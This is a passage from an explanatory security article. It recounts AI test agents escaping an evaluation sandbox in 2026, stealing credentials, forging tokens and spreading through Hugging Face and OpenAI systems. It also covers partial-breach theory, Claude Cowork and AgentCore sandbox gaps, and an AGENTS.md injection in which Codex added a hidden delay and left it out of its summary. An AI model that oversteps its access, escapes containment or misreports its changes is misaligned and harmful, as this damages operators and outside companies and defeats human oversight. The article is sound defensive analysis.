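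The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. One agent wrote a small control program, which the compromised workers downloaded and ran. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. This traffic may have been less conspicuous because the workers' job was to handle such datasets. The program also automated the survey of each machine and part of the search for credentials. When it started, it sent back details of the worker's processes and network, along with temporary credentials for the node.

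Some stolen keys could be used to create more credentials. On 12 July, an agent forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and used the token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. A system that trusts a signing key will accept any token made with it, including one for an account whose password the attacker doesn't know.

The company's private network used Tailscale, software that lets approved devices connect to internal systems from anywhere. The agents already had root on a node and a store of 136 keys, so they could use a valid key to enroll the container at Modal as an approved device. Tailscale (2026) says that they exploited no vulnerability in its product.

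The agents downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and proposed the change for review, which caused Hugging Face's automated testing system to run code that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or a production system.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, largely from logs on the sandbox at Modal. Actions that left no trace there or in Hugging Face's own records would be missing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days.

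Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An agent that found a credential or a working technique could post it for the others to use. Because many agents were working at once and sharing what they found, the 13 hours is a poor guide to how quickly a single intruder would spread, although a team of people could divide the work in a similar way.

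#### The spread inside OpenAI

The agents also spread through OpenAI's own research systems, mainly on 19 July. OpenAI describes this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

On 13 July, agents took over Artifactory by running code there and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. The incident on 19 July began when agents based on a different internal model found key material left over from that takeover in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running in Artifactory, because they could create new credentials at any time.

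By 14:43, agents had taken tokens from a compromised worker's files and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a service that stores them. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59, agents in an Artifactory container gained root on the node running it by adapting an existing exploit for a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to that machine. As described earlier, containers have this weakness because they share a kernel with their host.

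The agents then became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster. They created a pod with access to a host's files and set up public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. At 17:34, an agent solved an ExploitGym challenge in the intended way. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

#### What held

Some of the barriers worked in a separate part of the attack on Hugging Face. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model ran code on a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's node. The agent used them to read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets.

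Another agent had used a worker's service-account token to read the secret that let it see other clusters. Both agents had code running on the same kind of worker, but the credentials they tried had very different permissions, so running code on a worker did not automatically give an agent control of the cluster. The first agent would have had to find a credential with more permissions, as the other agents did.

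Modal's isolation also held. The agents had root in a customer's container, but Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The isolation protected Modal and its other customers but did little for Hugging Face, because the agents only needed a computer with internet access, and they could use the container as one without escaping it.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The limited extent of the incident may reflect what the agents were targeting as much as what Hugging Face's defences prevented. Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain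 English* that finding no unauthorised package shipped doesn't establish that nobody had the access to change one.

#### Detection and clean-up

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. It also had Modal shut the agents out of the customer's container. Wijk and colleagues found that on 13 July, agents noticed their tokens no longer worked. One posted a warning to the message board, while others decided to wait for access to return.

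Much of the attack had already ended by then. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably killed them. The remaining agents still joined the private network and copied source code the following night, but nobody knows how much further the full group would have gone.

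When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating the activity in its research systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

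The clean-up at OpenAI gives some idea of how many ways the agents had created to regain access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards. OpenAI reinstalled the nodes it knew the agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It removed Artifactory from that research environment and later redesigned the environment.

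### How typical was the incident?

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards in its public products, including filters for dangerous cyber requests. It had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that in its own later experiment, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product. This result concerns whether agents will attack, not what a stolen token can open, and a human criminal would have no such safeguards.

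How the two companies had arranged their credentials made a large difference. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which gave agents in separate tests the same starting point. At Hugging Face, a worker that processed datasets could obtain the secret for a tool that managed access to many clusters. At a company that gave each worker only the permissions it needed, most of the intruders might have stopped where the GPT-5.6 Sol agent did. The incident is good evidence that a foothold can spread within hours when powerful credentials are within reach, but it doesn't show how many companies have this weakness.

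It also doesn't provide a success rate. OpenAI mentions "a variety of" unsuccessful attempts without counting them, and a total of 17,600 recovered actions includes steps that achieved very little. Public cases are also unrepresentative of intrusions, because a congressional inquiry or technical report is unlikely to cover an attacker who reaches a process with no useful credentials, finds nothing else to exploit and gives up.

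## Why is a partial sandbox breach often treated as a total one?

Security teams often treat a partial breach as a total one because they rarely know how far it has gone, and because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. In a partial breach, some of the limits a sandbox was meant to enforce fail and others hold. Suppose the photo service resizes pictures in a sandbox where code can read only the incoming folder, can contact only one internal server, and cannot gain root. If an attacker finds a way to contact a second server, the limits on files and root may still hold, but the operator will probably rebuild the machine and replace its passwords.

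Four arguments support treating a partial breach as total. Systems the sandbox is permitted to reach may connect to others, security layers may share parts, the consequences of a breach are hard to list in full, and a compromised machine's own reports are unreliable. Each argument applies only under certain conditions, and an operator can often check whether those conditions exist.

### A permitted destination brings its own connections

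Most sandboxes need some contact with other systems, so the operator writes an allowlist of the destinations that code inside may contact. Each destination has connections of its own, so an allowlist "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over", as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) puts it. OpenAI's test agents escaped through a package server that could contact the whole internet.

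If code in the sandbox can take over server B, and B can contact server C, the code can therefore reach C through B even though C isn't on the list. In the photo service, the only permitted destination might be a server that stores thumbnails. If that server has a flaw and can query the customer database, an attacker can get from the sandbox to the database in two steps.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Under the paper's proposed transitivity rule, any program that the confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. An allowlist that includes an untrusted, unconfined server breaks this rule.

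An attacker can sometimes misuse an allowed network destination without taking it over. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Following the instructions, the agent used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter checked only the destination, so it let the upload through.

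Anthropic concluded that an allowlist grants access to every function available at the listed addresses. It fixed the problem with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, which blocked the attacker's key without removing the address from the list.

An operator can limit transitive reach in other ways. GitLab recommends blocking package server functions that ordinary downloads never use, and letting the server contact only the software registries it needs. If the photo service's thumbnail server can't open connections to anything else, an attacker who takes it over gets the thumbnails but has no route to the database. How far a breach can spread this way depends on what the systems the server is allowed to contact can do, not on the sandbox failure itself.

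### Layers that share parts can fail together

Operators often combine several layers of protection so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose a sandbox has three layers that each fail against 1% of attacks, independently of one another. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one layer has already failed, the chance that the other two fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher, but the sandbox would still stop nearly every attack.

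The picture changes if the layers share a part, such as a kernel. Suppose each layer still has its own 1% chance of failing, but there is also a 0.1% chance that one flaw in the shared part defeats all three:

- The chance of total failure is now about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than with independent layers.
- Any particular layer fails in about 1.1% of attacks, which combines its own weakness with the shared flaw.
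- If the operator sees one layer fail, the chance that the shared flaw is responsible is about 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%. In that case, the other layers have failed as well.

If one layer has failed, the chance of total failure is therefore one in 10,000 in the first example and roughly one in 11 in the second. Containers are closer to the second example, since one flaw in the host's kernel may remove their limits on files, network access and processes together.

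#### Claude Cowork

Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. The kernel inside the virtual machine enforces four of them, so an agent that gains root there could defeat all four. Anthropic kept these four simple because it relied on the two enforced outside the virtual machine. It wrote that the virtual machine had access to the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

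In July 2026, the security firm Accomplish AI reported a serious gap in this arrangement. According to The Hacker News, Cowork for Mac gave the virtual machine read and write access to the computer's entire file system, but only the virtual machine's root user could see it. After one short message from the researchers, the agent used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root. It could then read and change any file the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

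The limit on files depended on the same kernel as the limits inside the virtual machine, although it seemed to come from the virtual machine itself. The attack therefore didn't need a flaw in the hypervisor. Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders that the user had connected. Root access in the virtual machine would then have exposed only those folders, and the breach would have stayed partial.

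Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it reasoned that the attack depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and that adopting the Linux patch would resolve it. The patch would stop the demonstrated attack, but another kernel flaw that gave the agent root could expose the same files.

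The researchers estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally. Newer versions avoid the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials on a Mac* noted that people who chose to run Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened their settings. According to an Anthropic support page, local sessions on Pro and Max plans now cover only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026.

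SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports a separate finding on Windows, where someone who could already run code on the computer could become root in Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a security issue because the attacker needed code execution on the host first. This reply follows the usual practice of treating code execution as broad access, since an attacker running code as the user can normally read the user's files without Cowork. But the virtual machine could give the attacker a place to work that the computer's security tools can't inspect.

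#### Sandboxes inside a programming language

Some sandboxes run untrusted code in the same process as the program they protect. The code and the program then share memory, a language interpreter and often individual objects, so the sandbox has to block every route from a harmless object to a dangerous function.

Python once offered a restricted mode of this kind through a module called rexec. By default, code inside it could read files but not write to them. The code could also use ordinary Python objects, which contain references to their types and, through those types, to other parts of the language. One overlooked reference could let the code reach a function that lacked the restriction on writing. Python's developers disabled rexec in version 2.3, released in 2003, because it had known security holes that they couldn't readily fix. They removed it from Python 3.

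The vm2 library, a sandbox for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, has had similar trouble. vm2 wraps objects that pass between the untrusted code and the host program, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the wrapper. The maintainer discontinued vm2 in July 2023 after a series of critical escapes. Releases resumed in late 2025, and the project fixed another critical escape in January 2026.

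An escape from either sandbox gives the attacker all the permissions of the surrounding process. The breach can still be partial if the operator runs that process in a virtual machine with no useful credentials. The poor record of these sandboxes is a good reason not to rely on one as the only barrier, but it is weak evidence about barriers that share fewer parts with the code they contain.

### Nobody can list every consequence

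After a partial breach, the operator needs to know what the attacker could do next. A theorem about permissions shows that no procedure can answer this question for every possible system.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another process the right to read it.

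A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, such as an owner sharing a file with a colleague, so an operator would remove trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. A partial breach changes the starting table. If an attacker becomes the owner of the photo service's configuration file, for instance, the operator wants to know which other rights could then leak.

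Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general by showing that a table of permissions can imitate any Turing machine, the model of computation mentioned earlier:

1. Each position on the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol at each position becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, placed at the position the machine is reading.
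3. Each rule of the machine becomes one or more commands that check for the current state and symbol, delete them and add the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No procedure can check every permission system for leaks. A permission system can be built to simulate any Turing machine and leak a permission exactly when that machine halts, so a general leak checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing's 1936 result rules out.

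The theorem doesn't prevent an operator from analysing a particular system. Harrison and colleagues emphasise this and give a procedure for systems where each command performs only one operation, although they consider such systems unrealistic. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented that same year a specific system whose safety could be decided in time proportional to its size.

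Real computers can create only a limited number of objects, so the question is decidable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands for creating objects, it is complete in polynomial space, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. For large systems, a complete answer may take too long to be useful.

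Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected two errors in the original paper. One was in a proof about how hard the problem is for systems with single-operation commands, and the other was in the method for converting a question about one particular object into the general question. The main theorem still stands.

The model is also simpler than a real breach because it includes only the changes its commands allow. A memory flaw that gives an attacker root wouldn't appear in the table. The theorem is a reason to doubt any claim to have a general method for listing every consequence. But it doesn't imply that an attacker can reach everything, because a system can be safe even if no general procedure can prove it.

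Lampson's confinement problem concerns information rather than permissions. In his examples, a program could secretly send data to its owner by saving it in a temporary file that the owner can read, or by encoding it in the bill for using the program. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because nobody intended it for communication. Even if the signal is weak and noisy, a suitable code can get the data through.

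He thought there was unlikely to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, but he argued that the number of channels was finite and that designers could block them or limit how much data they carried. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who argued that designers could close most ordinary channels with little overhead but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

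Slowing the channel through which data leaks can keep a breach partial if the sandbox contains only bulky data, but not if it contains a short key that opens something larger. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of photographs would take about 250 years to leak, while a 32-byte key would take just over four minutes.

#### Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents in small virtual machines. Amazon originally described its sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". The security firm BeyondTrust (2026) found that this mode allowed Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which convert names such as example.com into network addresses. Someone who controls a domain can receive lookups for names within it and send replies, so code in the sandbox could send data out in the lookups and receive commands in the replies.

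DNS resembles the bill in Lampson's example because the system had a legitimate reason to use the channel and an outsider could see what passed through it. Only the network limit failed, and the researchers didn't break out of the virtual machine. What an attacker could steal therefore depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter.

BeyondTrust found that a default role in Amazon's starter toolkit gave access to all the secrets stored in a customer's account and permission to read all of its S3 storage. An attacker with this role could have taken far more than the file the agent was analysing. With a role that had no permissions, they could have taken only the data already in the interpreter.

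Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found the gap. It argues, without giving figures, that customers often give these interpreters powerful permissions because they trust the "sandbox" guarantee. If so, the promise of complete isolation made the consequences of a partial failure worse.

Amazon reproduced BeyondTrust's report within days in September 2025. It deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, then decided in December to change its documentation instead. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Amazon considered the behaviour intended and recommended a different network mode for complete isolation. Amazon said publicly that the sandbox needed DNS to work with its S3 storage service. According to BeyondTrust, Amazon closed the route on 15 April 2026, after the public disclosure.

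### A compromised machine can't be trusted to report on itself

An operator investigating a breach might check which programs are running and which files have changed. The tools for this get their information from the kernel. If an attacker has gained root and altered the kernel or the tools, their output may omit the attacker's program. A security scan on the same machine may have the same problem.

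For this reason, the usual advice after a serious compromise is to wipe the machine and rebuild it from a trusted copy. Removing what the attacker added is riskier because the operator may not find it all. Hugging Face and OpenAI both rebuilt systems after the 2026 incident.

The advice is strongest when the attacker could have changed the parts of the system that produce the reports. Code running under the photo service's ordinary account can't normally alter the kernel, so information from the kernel is still reliable unless the attacker has gained more permissions. The operator can also use evidence from outside the machine, such as logs already sent to another server. An attacker who controls only the original machine can't rewrite those logs, though they may be incomplete.

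Strong isolation can reduce outside evidence of what an attacker did. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that an organisation's endpoint security tools, which monitor its computers for attacks, couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Cowork's activity also didn't appear in audit logs. Administrators could export event records separately, but Anthropic acknowledged that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. An organisation with few independent records would struggle to show that an attacker hadn't got out of the virtual machine.

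Rebuilding works only if the replacement is clean. Rapid7 describes a flaw in earlier versions of Cowork for Mac, which checked that the virtual machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker but didn't check its contents. An attacker running code under the user's account could alter the image, and Cowork would use it the next time it started, so restarting the virtual machine would bring the attacker's code back. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with agents that keep memories or instruction files between sessions, because malicious instructions saved there load again at every start.

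A rebuild also doesn't revoke stolen credentials or fix software flaws, as OpenAI found when its agents got through the rebuilt package server.

### When rebuilding pays

The decision to rebuild depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose rebuilding a system costs $50,000, while missing a remaining intruder would cost $10 million. If the chance of a remaining intruder is *p*, leaving the system alone costs *p* × $10 million on average. Rebuilding is cheaper when this exceeds $50,000, which happens when *p* is above 0.5%.

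Treating a partial breach as total is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not a claim that the attacker has full access. An operator who is 98% sure that the intruder has gone should therefore still rebuild, even though it may later turn out that most of the defences held.

If rebuilding would prevent only half of the expected loss, perhaps because the intruder has already copied some data, the threshold doubles to 1%. If the operator can replace a container automatically for a few cents, even a slight suspicion justifies rebuilding it. A hospital that would have to shut down a critical system to rebuild it might need much stronger evidence. Reliable outside logs can be worth paying for if they reduce the estimated chance of a remaining intruder below the threshold.

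The layer calculation so far covers a single attempt, but attackers can often try again. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 39% over 100 tries and 99% over 1,000.

Retries could also change the decision in the example with three independent layers. After one layer has failed, each try has a one in 10,000 chance of defeating the other two, so the cumulative chance passes the 0.5% threshold after about 50 tries. The table uses the costs above and counts a breach of all three layers as a missed intruder.

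| Situation after one layer fails | Chance that all layers fail | Average cost of not rebuilding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, one try | 0.01% | $1,000 | Leave the system alone |
| Possible shared flaw, one try | About 9% | About $900,000 | Rebuild |
| Independent layers, 1,000 tries | About 9.5% | About $950,000 | Rebuild |

The figure in the last row applies only if the attacker has to defeat both remaining layers in the same try. An attacker who can defeat one layer and keep that access while working on the next would need only about 200 tries on average, or 100 for each layer.

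Real attempts are rarely fully independent. An attack that has failed once will often fail again if the software hasn't changed, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. A monitoring system might also stop the attacker long before the thousandth try.

Anthropic provides figures for a rough comparison, although they concern prompt injection rather than sandbox escape. On one benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1%. The measured rate may be lower because some attacks kept failing for the same reason, or because the 0.1% is rounded. A rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give just under 6% over 100 attempts. The measured success rate over 100 attempts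 was still at least 50 times the reported single-attempt rate.

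## When is code execution worth little, and when is it not needed?

Anyone who publishes a web page can run code, usually JavaScript, on visitors' computers. This code usually doesn't get broad access to the computer, because browser developers assume that the code on any page may be hostile and restrict what it can do.

### How browsers contain code from strangers

Suppose a customer has the photo service open in one browser tab and their bank in another. The photo service's JavaScript can rearrange its own page and contact its own server, but it has no command for opening arbitrary files on the customer's computer. If the page needs a picture, the browser shows a file chooser and gives the page only the file the customer picks. This works much like a capability, since the page never names a file itself.

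The bank tab needs protection too, because the browser is logged in to the bank. Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which normally lets a script read data only from its own origin (the same protocol, domain and port). The photo service's script can send a request to the bank, but the browser won't let it read the reply unless the bank allows it.

These rules work only while the browser works correctly. A memory flaw in the part that runs JavaScript may let a page execute processor instructions directly, which can ignore the limits of the language. Chrome therefore divides its work between processes. A renderer process draws the page and runs its scripts inside a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's files. To get anything from outside the sandbox, the renderer sends a message to the browser process, which has the user's permissions and decides whether to allow the request. Chrome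 also puts pages from different sites in separate renderers, a defence called Site Isolation, so that an attacker who takes over one renderer doesn't find data from another site, such as a bank, in the same memory.

An attacker who takes over a renderer can run any instructions there, but if the victim was visiting the attacker's own page, the data in that renderer may be worth nothing. To get further, the attacker needs another flaw, perhaps in the kernel or the browser process. The browser process is a large target because a renderer can send it hundreds of different kinds of message, according to the *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

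### How Chrome rates code execution

The same guidelines rate a flaw mainly by what an attacker could reach with it, so the rating for code execution depends on where the code runs.

| What the flaw allows | Does the attacker run code outside a sandbox? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A web page corrupts memory in the browser process | Potentially | Critical |
| A chain of flaws takes a web page's code out of the sandbox | Yes | Critical |
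| A web page reads any file on the computer | No | Critical |
| A web page runs code inside a renderer | No | High |
| An attacker already in control of a renderer escapes from it | Yes | High |
| A script gets around the same-origin policy completely | No | High |
| An attacker runs code in the sandboxed compiler for Apple's Metal graphics system | No | Medium |

Chromium rates a renderer escape only High because an attacker can't use it without first taking over a renderer by some other means. Combined with a flaw that allows that takeover, it is rated Critical. Chromium aims to deliver fixes to all Chrome users in under 30 days for Critical flaws and under 60 days for High ones.

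The clearest case of code execution that is worth little is in the Metal compiler, which translates shaders, small programs that run on the graphics processor. The compiler can send very few kinds of message to the process that uses it, so an attacker who takes it over can do little more than write shaders of their choice. By contrast, a flaw that lets a web page read local files is rated Critical even though the attacker runs only the page's ordinary scripts.

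Mozilla takes a similar approach with Firefox. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves Mozilla's top reward category for attacks that compromise Firefox's parent process, the equivalent of Chrome's browser process. Mozilla also planned to move graphics work into a separate sandboxed process on every operating system during 2026, and to stop counting flaws in that code as full sandbox escapes. The same programming mistake in graphics code is less serious once that code has fewer permissions.

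### What Google pays for it

Google also pays outside researchers who report these flaws. In March 2025, its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $55,000 for demonstrating code execution in a sandboxed process, such as a renderer, and up to $250,000 for demonstrating it in a process without a sandbox. The larger reward was for attacks that start from a renderer the attacker already controls. A researcher who also found a way to take over the renderer could receive both rewards, up to $305,000 in total.

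In April 2026, Google cut the base reward for a memory flaw to $500, with increases for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit, SecurityWeek reported. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google also dropped its extra rewards for code execution in a renderer. Google said AI had made such finds "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). Google kept a bonus of up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain that ends in the browser process.

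Actual payments under these rules could be small. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for a Critical flaw reported in August, and an earlier Google list (2026) shows $1,000 and $500 for two High-severity flaws.

Google raised the base reward to $2,000 in October. According to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), Google now pays up to $8,000 for a memory flaw in a renderer and up to $20,000 for one in the browser, network or graphics process. It also pays up to $20,000 for sandbox escapes that don't involve memory flaws. Okdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026) reports that Google limited the full-chain bonus to four awards and had made all four by 16 October.

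The top reward for an unsandboxed process was about 4.5 times the renderer reward in 2025 and is 2.5 times the renderer reward now. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the older rewards required working code execution and the newer ones require only control over what the program writes to memory. Rewards also reflect how hard a flaw is to find and how much Google wants to hear about it. The renderer reward fell because researchers could find such flaws more easily, but Chromium still rates them High. Google pays more under both schedules for escaping the sandbox than for running code inside it.

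### Chen's rule

Raymond Chen, a Windows engineer at Microsoft, argues in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006) that a flaw that lets someone run code is a security hole only if it lets them do something they couldn't do before.

His example is a program that crashes when a user types a very long file name into its "Save" box. With enough work, the user could design a file name that makes the program run instructions of their choice. But the user is sitting at the computer and can already run any program they like, with the same permissions. Chen compares this to complaining that a burglar can open a window from the inside, when the burglar would have to be in the house already.

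The same mistake would be a security hole in a Windows service or a Unix program that runs as root, because the user would gain permissions they lacked. It would also be a security hole if a stranger on the internet could trigger it, since the stranger couldn't run anything on the computer before. With ImageTragick, for example, a photographer who attacks ImageMagick with a file on their own laptop gains nothing, but a stranger who uploads the file to the photo service gains the service's permissions.

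Chen returned to the subject in a 2023 post on Microsoft's site about a report that a Windows component could run any command. To use it, an attacker first had to persuade the victim to run a malicious program. Microsoft asked what the component let the attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise, and the person who reported it didn't know. The malicious program could already run commands with the victim's permissions without the component. Chen jokingly calls such reports "Code execution leads to code execution".

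The rule depends on knowing what the attacker could already do. A script on a web page already runs code, so running more code within the same limits gains the attacker nothing. But if the script escapes the browser's sandbox, the attacker gains access to the user's files, and the escape can't be dismissed on the grounds that the script was already running code. The attacker's starting access can be harder to determine when an AI agent is involved.

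### The AGENTS.md dispute

In July 2025, a security team at the chipmaker NVIDIA reported an attack on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a developer asks Codex to change a program's greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". The program uses a library that the team had made malicious:

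1. Codex starts the task in an isolated environment with no internet access for the agent, and the build process runs code from the library.
2. The library looks for a setting that exists in Codex's environment. If it doesn't find the setting, it behaves normally.
3. If it finds the setting, it writes a file called AGENTS.md. Codex reads files with this name as trusted instructions about a project.
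4. The file tells Codex to add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and not to mention the change.
5. Codex adds the delay, along with a comment asking AI tools not to mention it when they summarise the changes.

Codex then proposed its changes to the developer with a summary that left out the delay. A developer who relied on the summary would have approved a program that did nothing for its first five minutes.

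OpenAI asked how much risk this added beyond that of an ordinary malicious library, and whether a reviewer could see the change. NVIDIA replied that reviewing changes by hand has limits and that an attacker could use AI to adapt the attack. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment", but argued that agents make malicious libraries risky in a new way.

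By Chen's rule, OpenAI was right about the attack that NVIDIA demonstrated. The library was already running code in the build environment. The finished program also called the library each time it ran, so the attacker could have put a five-minute delay in the library without using Codex.

The attack did give the attacker a better hiding place. The delay was in the developer's own code, where it would stay even if the developer later removed the library, and the summary concealed it. A careful reviewer could still have found it by reading the changed lines. NVIDIA suggests that an attacker might use the same method to run code in the automated checks that follow a proposed change. If those checks ran on a machine with more permissions, and the library couldn't otherwise run there, the attacker would gain new access. But automated checks often build the whole program, including the library,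 so the attacker might already be able to run code there.

Chen's rule helps a company decide whether it has a flaw to fix, but is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker can do. NVIDIA's advice includes using exact, known versions of libraries and stopping agents from changing their own instruction files. Both steps make sense whether or not OpenAI accepts the report as a vulnerability.

### How severity scores treat code execution

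Analysts using version 3.1 of CVSS, the severity scale used earlier for ImageMagick, rate the damage to three things: confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each rating has a number, which is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The formula first combines the three:

Combined damage = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, the impact is 6.42 times this figure. The formula then adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit. For a simple attack over a network, with no login and no action by a user, that number is:

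8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place. For a flaw that lets an attacker read everything but change nothing, the combined damage is 0.56 and the impact is 0.56 × 6.42, or about 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives about 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

CVSS 3.1 uses a different formula when the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component (a change of scope). If D is the combined damage, the impact is 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)¹⁵. The formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. The table compares four flaws that are equally easy to exploit.

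| Damage | Combined damage | Impact | Sum before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for confidentiality, none for the others | 0.560 | 3.60 | 7.48 | 7.5 |
| Low for all three | 0.525 | 3.37 | 7.26 | 7.3 |
| High for all three | 0.915 | 5.87 | 9.76 | 9.8 |
| High for all three, beyond the vulnerable component | 0.915 | 6.05 | 10.73, after multiplying by 1.08 | 10.0 |

The formula has no separate entry for code execution, so an analyst has to turn "the attacker can run code" into three damage ratings, usually all high. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026) shows this for a command injection flaw in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The flaw scores 8.8 instead of 9.8 because the attacker needed a basic login.

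This choice matters for the version of the photo service that resizes pictures in a separate process with few permissions. An attacker who ran code there could read the pictures waiting in one folder and tamper with some thumbnails. An analyst who looked at those permissions might rate all the damage as low and score the flaw 7.3, which is "high" but slightly below the score for a flaw that only lets an attacker read data. An analyst who assumed that code execution means full impact would score the same flaw 9.8, which is "critical".

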